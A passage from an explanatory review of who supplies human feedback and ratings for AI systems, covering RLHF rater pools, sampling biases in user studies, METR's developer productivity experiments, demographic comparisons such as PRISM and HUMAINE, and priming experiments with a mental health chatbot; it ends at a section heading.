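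The prompts also came from a narrow group, mostly OpenAI's customers, who for most of the project had to join through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. A representative pool of raters would not have made up for this, because raters can only judge answers to the prompts they are given.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of its own raters. A second group of raters, who came from the same two companies but had not taken the screening test, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time for the held-out group and 72.4% for the groups used in training. This is decent evidence that a few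 raters with unusual tastes did not determine the result, but neither check would detect a preference shared by everyone who works for these two companies.

Anthropic's early data came from an even smaller core of people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company invited US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. Anthropic then looked at the roughly 20 workers who had supplied about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. It also hired freelancers through Upwork.

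Anthropic selected its raters for their writing and did not screen them on their choices between replies, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 examples and agreed only about 63% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. They had also tried MTurk workers from other countries and found the data considerably lower in quality, but they based this on spot checks, not a systematic study.

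The finished data contain about 162,000 comparisons. Suppose 20 people supplied 80% of them in equal shares, a very large number of people supplied the rest, and the within-rater correlation was 0.05, as in the earlier InstructGPT example. The effective sample size could then never exceed

1 / (0.05 × 20 × 0.04²) = 625

however many comparisons those people made. Unequal shares among the 20 would lower the limit further. The real figure may be higher, because the 80% describes an early stage of the project and nobody has published the correlation. Other researchers have reused the data widely, including Siththaranjan and colleagues in their jailbreak experiment, so the habits of a few prolific MTurk workers may have spread well beyond Anthropic's own models.

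### What developers disclose now

Outsiders know less about the raters behind current models than about those behind InstructGPT. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), a paper on the values that RLHF passes on, notes that OpenAI discloses few details about how it collects feedback, so it relies on the InstructGPT paper to describe the process. It also argues that the range of people giving feedback has improved greatly, because users in 193 countries can now rate ChatGPT's answers. This argument is weak because the number of countries where users can rate answers does not show how many ratings come from each.

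Documents released with new models contain little about raters. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic wrote that it works with data-work platforms whose workers choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke failures. In the GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI listed human trainers among its sources of training data. Neither company said how many people did this work, where they lived or how the labels were divided among them. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes leading research on training as often hidden inside large technology companies, and notes that a large industry sells RLHF as a service. A developer that buys ratings from a supplier may itself know little about the raters.

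Companies disclose somewhat more about one kind of user study, surveys of how much AI speeds up technical work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed several in a May report. Anthropic reported surveys of fewer than 20 people in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and a Slack poll of 130 in its card for Claude Mythos. Such surveys inform judgments about whether AI is accelerating AI research. Fewer than 20 answers are weak support for such a judgment, but readers can see this because the number was published.

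### Who takes part in published research

Academic papers are easier to audit, because the methods section is supposed to describe the participants. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) examined every paper from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Of 3,269 papers, 2,768 reported a study with human participants. At least 73% of the findings came from Western samples, though less than 12% of the world's population lives in Western countries. The conference had published nothing about the people of 102 countries, more than half of all countries.

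The true Western share is likely to be higher than 73%, because only 39% of the papers gave detailed information about participants' country, and papers whose participants were probably American rarely did so. In the roughly one-third of papers that described participants' education, around 70% of participants had been to college.

Samples are probably narrow because researchers recruit people who are nearby. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), summarising earlier work, reports that in about 81% of the CHI papers that named a country, the participants lived in the country where the authors worked. Papers at FAccT, a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI, drew on a narrower range of countries than CHI papers did. In the paper's own audit of FAccT, 84% of the papers that could be analysed relied exclusively on people from Western countries,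 and 63% exclusively on people from the US.

But the FAccT figures measure something slightly different from participation. Septiandri and colleagues could use only 128 of 416 papers, and their count includes people whose records appear in reused datasets. One dataset describes 1,000 people who applied for credit in Germany. Thirteen papers used it, so it counts as 13,000 participants, though none of these people joined a study of AI. This method is a sensible way to show how much researchers rely on a few datasets, but the resulting figure of 93.6% American participants doesn't tell us what share of volunteers were American.

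Research on robots has a similar skew. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of studies in which people interact with robots, found that 79.2% of participants with a reported nationality came from Western countries. The skew in psychology was worse. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024), an audit of a conference on social media research, cites a well-known 2010 estimate that 96% of participants in psychology studies came from WEIRD populations. These percentages can't be ranked precisely, because one audit counts findings, another papers and a third people. They also depend on the definition of "Western". Linxen and colleagues and Septiandri and colleagues both used a cultural classification that leaves out Japan and South Korea, so a study of Tokyo office workers counts as non-Western even though they may resemble the usual participants in wealth and education.

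These audits show who took part, but none of them reran a study with different people, so they don't show whether the results would have changed. For some questions, the participants' country probably makes little difference. For example, if half the participants can't find the undo button, people in other countries will likely struggle to find it too.

For other questions, there is good reason to expect groups of users to differ. Septiandri and colleagues give the example of smartphone privacy. In parts of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, women in particular may find it socially unacceptable to refuse to share their phones, so they need ways to delete or hide things. Designers often assume instead that each phone has one user, protected by a screen lock. A study of people who never share their phones would miss the need to delete or hide things, however many people took part. To learn how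 often chatbot ratings differ between groups, researchers have to compare the groups directly, as the PRISM and HUMAINE projects did.

### What a sample of twelve can show

Many user studies are very small. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine reviewed every paper from the 2014 conference and found samples ranging from 1 person to 916,000. The most common size was 12. Sample sizes varied with the method and setting.

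Twelve people can be enough to find problems. If a fault in a chatbot affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of 12 randomly chosen people runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)¹²

A test with a dozen people has a 93% chance of revealing a fault that affects 20% of users, and a 72% chance of revealing one that affects 10%. A developer who wants a list of things to fix can therefore learn a lot from a dozen people, fix what they found, and test again with another dozen. But the same test has only an 11% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1% of users, which is a million people if the product has a hundred million users.

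The same 12 people provide very little evidence of how common a problem is. If three of them run into it, the best estimate is that it affects 25% of users, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%, so it could affect only a few users or most of them. If none of the 12 runs into it, it could still affect up to about 22% of users, so the finding that "participants had no difficulty with the interface" is weaker than it sounds.

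All of this assumes that participants are drawn at random. Twelve sighted graduate students from the researchers' own department will not show how the system works with a screen reader, so the chance of finding a screen-reader fault falls from the formula's 93% to zero. Coyne's argument for a diverse pool therefore also applies to finding faults.

### Volunteers and borrowed answers

Online recruitment makes large samples affordable, but on most research platforms, people browse a list of studies and pick the ones that suit them. A study advertised as about AI may attract people who like AI or have strong complaints about it.

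Low response rates leave a lot of room for selection bias. METR's report in May described a survey of 349 technical workers, most of them recruited through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), academic directories, the social network X and METR staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. If a tenth of those emailed were heavy AI users, and 8% of them replied compared with 1.3% of everyone else, the overall response rate would still be about 2%, but heavy users would make up about 40% of the respondents. METR doesn't know whether anything like this happened, but says its results plausibly suffer from significant selection bias.

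A better method is to choose people first and then persuade them to answer. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a survey of 2,021 people from an Ipsos panel. Ipsos, a polling firm, recruits the panel by drawing addresses at random, so nobody can join by responding to an advertisement. This reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because people can still decline the invitation. It also costs more than posting a study online. The method suits questions about the general public better than questions about small groups such as AI researchers, because a random sample of addresses would include almost none of them.

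A newer problem is that participants may use a language model to write their answers. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of 44 MTurk workers paid to summarise medical abstracts had done so. The estimate was based on keystroke recordings and a program trained to recognise AI-written text. In a follow-up, asking workers not to use a language model and making copying and pasting harder cut the estimated rate by about half. These estimates depend on an imperfect detector, and rates may be lower for tasks that people are less likely to give to a chatbot than summarising.

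Later evidence suggests that people also use language models to answer surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of people surveyed on a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. AI-written answers were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT was released. More positive answers shift a survey's average, and more uniform answers make that average look more precise.

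Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that completes whole surveys by itself as an invented person, whereas both of the previous studies involved real people getting help. The program passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are trick questions used to catch careless participants, for about five cents a survey. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to flip the predicted outcome in any of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. This shows that the usual checks no longer work against a determined cheat. The study doesn't measure how many people cheat this way, and a close election poll is unusually easy to flip.

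Chatbot-written answers are a particular problem for studies of AI. A participant who has a chatbot describe their experience of using a chatbot supplies no human judgment. A rater could likewise paste two responses into another model and copy its choice, and the developer would then be training on AI feedback it believed was human. It is unclear how often this happens. Raters may have less to gain from cheating than people doing writing tasks, since choosing between two short replies takes one click, but a copied choice also leaves no text that might reveal the cheating.

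### Programmers who would not give up AI

The pool of participants in METR's studies of programmers changed while the design of the experiment stayed much the same. The first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI tools made experienced developers faster. The developers listed real tasks from software projects they already worked on. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took and usually recorded their screens.

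METR's sample was small and highly selected. METR looked for active contributors to popular projects through its own networks, online forums and GitHub. Fifty-one people filled in an interest form. METR chose about 20 who had a lot of experience on their projects, and 16 completed a total of 246 tasks and were paid $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

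Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. According to their own time records, tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine learning researchers had also wrongly predicted reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The gap of about 40 percentage points between perceived and measured speed is the more important result for anyone who relies on user surveys. If METR had run only the exit survey, it would have concluded that AI sped the developers up by a fifth. They misjudged their speed even though they were careful and experienced and had just spent weeks doing the tasks.

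Random assignment gives good grounds for thinking that AI access caused the slowdown, but only for these 16 people, on these projects, with the tools of early 2025. Only 44% of them had used the main tool, a code editor called Cursor, before the study. Becker and colleagues wrote that the result did not imply that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail to help in this one. A newcomer to a small project, who doesn't yet know the code, might well have saved time with the same tools.

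METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. It still used a coin flip to decide whether developers could use AI on each task, but cut the pay to $50 an hour. By then, many programmers relied on AI agents that write and test code with little supervision, and more of them refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. One developer from the first study, invited back, said they were "torn" because they wanted to help but liked using AI.

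In a survey, 30–50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI cuts the time for eight of them by 5% and for the other two by 80%, so the average saving is 20%. If the developer does not submit the two tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will measure a saving of 5%. Random assignment does not correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that the developer submits.

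METR (2026) published the results in February and called them an unreliable signal. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals ran from a substantial saving to a 9% slowdown. METR thought the true saving was probably larger. It also judged that the missing developers and tasks were a minority, which limits the bias, but they probably included the heaviest AI users, who may be of most interest. The lower pay probably also drove some people away, so not every refusal reflects attachment to AI.

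Each remedy has drawbacks. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments so that fewer people refuse to take part. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none would stop people from choosing tasks strategically. But it would probably drive away even more developers who dislike working without AI, and it would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

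The survey METR published in May has the opposite weakness. It didn't require anyone to stop using AI, so heavy users had no reason to avoid the survey and may have been more eager than others to reply. Even if both kinds of study recruit from the same population, an experiment that forbids AI can underestimate its benefits because it loses enthusiasts, and a survey about AI can overestimate them because enthusiasts are drawn to the topic.

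In the survey, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR expected this gap because people may use AI to quickly do things that were hardly worth doing. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains in value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first experiment. METR points out that they may also have overcorrected or do different work.

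METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

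## Comparisons of ratings between groups of people

Researchers test whether a skewed pool of raters changes the results by giving the same task to people of different ages, countries or politics and comparing their answers. Average ratings differ enough between groups to change the order of some rankings of AI models. But a person's age, gender, race and education poorly predict how they will rate a particular text, and the size of the group differences depends heavily on the topic.

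### Letting different people choose the best model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants talked to 21 language models in late 2023. The UK and US samples had about 300 people each and were matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to limit the share of participants from countries with the most Prolific workers. All participants had to speak English.

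Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their use of chatbots and the qualities they wanted in one. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, and the average score for that quality was 54.

Each participant then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. Every rating in the dataset links to an anonymous profile of the person who gave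 it. Researchers have since used PRISM to train models, as in *PRISM-X* (2026).

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using everyone's ratings, then again using only some participants' ratings, to see how much the choice of people mattered. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants counted. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Rankings also varied with the topic of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in open-topic conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

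Some of these jumps may be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were almost tied. Fewer than 900 participants lived outside the UK and the US, and they were spread across several regions, so each regional ranking is based on a fairly small group.

Another analysis examined what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. The researchers drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative samples, found each panel's favourite model and looked up how the whole population had rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. Panels of 100 American men also made worse choices for the US population than representative panels of the same size did.

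Panels of 100 white Americans chose at least as well for the population as a whole as representative panels did, but worse for people who were not white. A developer who checked only the average rating would have missed this difference.

When US participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they rated it highest only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picks. No panel could therefore have chosen a model that pleased everyone.

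### A larger comparison by age, politics and ethnicity

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a much larger project that compared 28 models using 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose their own topic, and each message they typed went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they said which model was better, or declared a tie, on five points:

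- how well it did the task and reasoned
- its style of communication
- how smoothly it adapted to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- which was the overall winner

The study collected 119,890 judgments. An AI monitor warned participants who put in little effort, and the researchers removed those who received three warnings, who made up less than 1.6% of the sample.

The researchers recruited from 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in both the US and the UK, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each stratum supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons. Many people belonged to several strata, so if young Democrats liked a model, simple averages could not show whether age or politics was responsible.

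To separate the two, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model. Each AI model gets a general skill score, plus an adjustment for each age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. For a given rater, the advantage of model 1 over model 2 is

advantage = (skill₁ − skill₂) + (adjustment₁ − adjustment₂) / √3

where each model's adjustment is the sum of the three that apply to that rater. A further formula turns the advantage into the chances of a win, a tie and a loss. The method is hierarchical, which means that it estimates all the groups together and pulls an adjustment toward zero when there is little evidence for it. A few odd answers from one group therefore can't move a model far. The last step is post-stratification to census data. The method does assume that the adjustments simply add up, so that being young has the same effect on a Democrat's ratings as on a Republican's.

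Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, and Gemini came first in both countries.

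An average shift of 2.8 places may reflect only small differences in scores. Many of the lower-ranked models scored too closely for the data to separate them, so a tiny change could move one several places. The comparison between age, politics and ethnicity is more convincing, because these close scores affect all three. The result for Magistral also matters in practice, since a company serving young Americans would choose a different model from one serving pensioners.

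People found some qualities hard to judge. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% of judgements of the overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may have given them little chance to differ, since 71.5% were requests for information. Either way, a safety ranking based on ordinary chats would depend on about a third of the comparisons. Petrova and colleagues recommend using scenarios designed to raise ethical or safety problems.

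All three HUMAINE authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and would benefit if developers decided they needed carefully recruited samples. PRISM is not a fully independent check, because Kirk and colleagues also recruited through Prolific and thank Andrew Gordon, a HUMAINE author, for advice. Petrova and colleagues published their data, so others can repeat the analysis. Newer models have superseded the ones they ranked, and only a new round of ratings would show whether age still matters as much.

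### Whose opinions a model's answers resemble

Besides comparing preferences between chatbots, researchers can look for group differences by giving a model an opinion poll and seeing which group's answers are closest to the model's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established this kind of test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

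For each question, they measured how likely the model was to give each answer, and compared those probabilities with the shares of people who chose each one. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest total movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, counting each step along the scale as 1. With N possible answers,

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

averaged over all questions. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group splits evenly between the first two. A model that always gives the second answer is half a step away on average, so its alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. A model that always gives the fourth is 2.5 steps away and scores 0.17.

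All 60 groups resembled the general public more closely than any model did. Models trained without human feedback most resembled people with moderate politics and low incomes, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models most resembled liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, scored 0.774 for resemblance to liberals and 0.772 for resemblance to very conservative people. A later model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people.

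The gap between the two groups widened, but the later model also resembled both groups less. One reason is that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas even people with similar politics disagree with each other. The direction of the lean also varied by topic. On religion, for example, text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives.

The groups that OpenAI's models moved toward resemble the InstructGPT contractors, almost none of whom were over 65, so the raters may explain part of the shift. They cannot explain all of the results, because all the models matched people over 65 poorly, including those trained without human feedback. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no similar shift, and OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models. Santurkar and colleagues also caution that multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model writes in an ordinary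 conversation.

### Whose preferences reward models predict

Reward models offer a more direct way to study raters' influence, because developers train them to predict ratings. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested seven publicly available reward models. Yang had each model score every possible answer to a poll question, converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with people's answers.

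On questions built from PRISM, the reward models' alignment with participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, varied less between models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The correlation was strong for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), weak for ethnic groups (0.30) and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). Prompting a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group barely improved the match and often made it worse.

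These reward models came closest to the views of Southerners and people with less formal education, whereas Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned toward the views of highly educated people. The two studies tested different models, so both results may be right. The measure could also contribute to the difference, because a model that spread its probability evenly over all the answers would appear closest to the most divided group, even if it had learned nothing about that group's views. Closely spaced reward scores produce this even spread.

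Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided this problem by using people's ratings of actual chatbot answers. They took pairs of responses from PRISM and counted how often each of nine reward models gave the higher score to the response the participant had rated higher. For each trait, they compared the group with the highest agreement to the group with the lowest.

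| Trait | Gap between highest and lowest group, in percentage points, across nine reward models |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 |

The table exaggerates some differences, because the gap between the highest and lowest group tends to be large when a trait has many groups and some are tiny. For one reward model, a 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant, while for another, a 5.1-point gap between locations was highly significant. The significance test also overstates the evidence, because it treats up to 36 comparisons from one participant's opening turns as independent.

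Age comes last in this table, although it mattered most in HUMAINE. The two results are compatible. HUMAINE did not analyse religion or English proficiency. It also measured which chatbots people liked, whereas Li and colleagues measured how well reward models predicted people's choices. A reward model could predict old and young people's choices equally well even if they liked different things.

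### How little a person's traits explain

Other researchers doubt that demographic traits matter much. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten collections of ratings in which people had judged texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Information about the raters, which always included basic demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. Differences between the texts explained far more in most cases, up to about 70%. Much of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from individual raters being inconsistent.

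For comparison, Hu and Collier explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. The voting survey also recorded attitudes and behaviour, so the contrast isn't purely about demographics. Still, a person's background and politics are unsurprisingly a better guide to their vote than to whether they find an email polite.

For a stricter test in *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) collected about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained a language model to predict each person's rating. They gave one version only the text, another the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third the text and an ID number for the rater.

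When the model had trained on other ratings by the same person, the demographic details improved its predictions a little, and the person's ID number improved them much more. When it predicted ratings by new people, the demographic details added almost nothing. The earlier improvement had come mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique and so identified them as an ID number would. The model had learned how particular people rate texts, but very little about how women or older people in general rate them.

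This is strong evidence against predicting one person's ratings from four broad traits. It is weaker evidence about countries, because all the raters lived in the US, and about traits such as religion and politics, which were not among the model's inputs.

Groups do differ on some contentious questions. In *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 people saw pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups and judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of them. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose education ended at high school as for people with a bachelor's degree. If 30% of graduates accepted it, about 25% of the high-school group would. Men and women hardly differed.

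Lerner and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of comments that people disagreed about, so people might disagree less about everyday texts. Participants also disagreed more when one comment was about, for example, Catholics and the other was about women than when both were about religions.

How much groups differ in surveys also depends on the topic. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but only 1.5% in their confidence in banks. When language models simulated survey respondents, political views explained 60–69% of the variation on gender roles and up to 67% on banks. A developer who used simulated people to decide which groups to recruit would therefore overestimate how much the groups differ.

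### Weak prediction and a changed winner

A trait can be nearly useless for predicting individuals' choices and still determine which response most people prefer. Suppose two groups are the same size. On a close question, 55% of group A and 45% of group B prefer response 1, so the groups favor different responses. Yet knowing someone's group raises the chance of guessing their choice from 50% to only 55%, and group membership explains just 1% of the variation. On a lopsided question, 95% of group A and 65% of group B prefer response 1. Group membership now explains 14% of the variation, but both groups favor the same response.

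| | Variation explained by group | Response 1's share in a pool that is 80% A | Response 1's share in a pool that is 80% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close question | 1% | 53% | 47% |
| Lopsided question | 14% | 89% | 71% |

Only the weaker trait changes the winner, because the result depends on how close the contest is, and contests between good chatbots are often close. So Orlikowski and colleagues, who found that demographics barely help to predict a new rater's answers, and Petrova and colleagues, who found that age reorders a leaderboard, can both be right.

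Measuring the 10-point difference on the close question precisely would take several hundred people per group. With 100 in each, chance would typically shift the measured difference by about 7 points.

Small differences between groups can add up to a clear pattern across many questions. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained a program to predict which of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe) a person lived in from their answers to a long survey about values. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These countries are probably easier to tell apart than, for example, groups of Americans.

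### When all the answers are alike

People within a country also differ widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests. The researchers had selected some of the responses to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or personal freedom against economic and physical security. In all five countries, the average participant was near the middle, but many people leaned clearly in each direction.

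The 21 tested models varied much less. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular reasoning and personal freedom, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. That figure is generous because it includes everyone who scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

Even a representative pool of people can only express preferences among the answers they are shown. If a grieving person would like a reply that mentions their faith, but all four replies on the screen are secular, their choice can't show that preference. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers that reflected diverse values raised this to 60%. PRISM's participants rated answers produced in the usual way, so their ratings probably understate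 how much people differ.

### Why the groups differ

These comparisons can't establish why groups differ, because researchers can't randomly assign traits such as age. Older HUMAINE participants may prefer a different style of answer, have less experience with chatbots or ask about different things. If older people ask more about health and younger people more about technology, a model that is good at health questions will rank higher among older people even if everyone has the same tastes. Topics did differ between groups in PRISM, where older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

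When everyone rates the same answers, differences in topic can't explain differences in ratings. Kirk and colleagues came close to this by looking at groups of nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, and found that people still disagreed about the answers. Topic was therefore not the only cause of disagreement, but this result doesn't show which trait or experience was responsible.

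A single survey also cannot show whether a difference between age groups comes from age or from generation. Young adults may keep their current preferences in chatbots as they grow older, or they may come to share their parents' preferences.

Li and colleagues suggest that the differences by location and ethnicity in reward models reflect where the people who label data live. Testing this would require records of who supplied the ratings used to train each model, and developers often do not document that.

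### Countries and languages left out

HUMAINE covers two countries. PRISM covers many more, but Agarwal and colleagues note that over 40% of its participants came from the UK and the US, and over 65% were white. Recruiting elsewhere is difficult. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to judge their own models, but Prolific did not have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, so they ran the study only in India, Brazil and Japan.

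Instead of recruiting raters, one study started from an existing survey of values, which used trained interviewers and nationally representative samples in 92 countries. The study used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 invented preferences between chatbot replies. This method reaches people whom online platforms miss, but those people never saw the replies, and their views on work or family may not determine which reply they would choose. The invented replies are also all in English.

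Results in English may not hold in other languages, even within one country. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi than in English. An Indian who uses a chatbot in Hindi may therefore be judging noticeably different answers from those PRISM's English-speaking participants rated.

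## Experiments that change what participants are told about an AI system

In these experiments, everyone uses the same AI system and answers the same rating questions, but researchers randomly assign the introduction each person reads. If the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the introduction caused the difference. Researchers can't test the effects of age or country this way, because they can't randomly assign them.

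Some researchers show each person only one description of the AI system. Others have each person do the task several times under different descriptions, in random order. Repeating the task lets researchers compare each person with themselves, so stable differences between people don't affect the comparison and the study needs fewer participants. But people get better with practice, and someone who sees two descriptions can more easily guess what the researchers are testing.

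### One chatbot, three introductions

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested three introductions to a mental health support chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 participants talked to it for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Before the conversation, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, a second that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler rule-based program from the 1960s.

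Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* reports that people who had read the caring description found the chatbot more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than the other two groups did. They also rated its mental health advice higher.

Participants were much less likely to believe the warning than the other descriptions. MIT News reports that 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those given the warning. Axios reports that only 24% of the GPT-3 users warned that the chatbot would manipulate them into buying its service perceived it as malicious. The two figures for the warning may cover different people. If the 44% includes both chatbots, and equal numbers of warned people used each, then about 64% of the warned ELIZA users believed the warning. Scientific American reports that most people in all three groups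 had the experience they had been led to expect, which fits neither figure.

The researchers suggested two reasons why so many people rejected the warning. Pataranutaporn told Axios that people may be biased toward seeing the good in a chatbot and may want to evaluate it for themselves. Liu told MIT News that a warning may make people suspicious in general, so they form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they are given. Liu also told The Tech (2023), MIT's student newspaper, that many of the people who read the warning later described the chatbot's motive as caring or said it had none.

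Another, simpler explanation is that the warning was false and people had half an hour of conversation in which to notice. A study in which the chatbot did try to sell something would show whether people ignore warnings in general or only those that don't match their experience.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found that people who perceived a caring motive rated the chatbot as more trustworthy. This is weaker evidence about the effect of descriptions, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read but not what they believed. Someone who generally likes chatbots may both think this one cares and trust it. Comparing people by the description they read avoids this problem.

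Each participant used one of two programs, but people using the same program did not all get the same replies. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively in turn. People who thought it was manipulative had increasingly negative conversations. Scientific American reports that this feedback loop did not appear with ELIZA.

Some of the higher ratings may therefore have been accurate, because the people who gave them may have had better conversations. Researchers could check this by showing the saved conversations to new raters who had not read an introduction. A developer that collects ratings from live conversations has the same problem, because an introduction can change both the system's replies and how people rate them.

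### AI systems that did nothing

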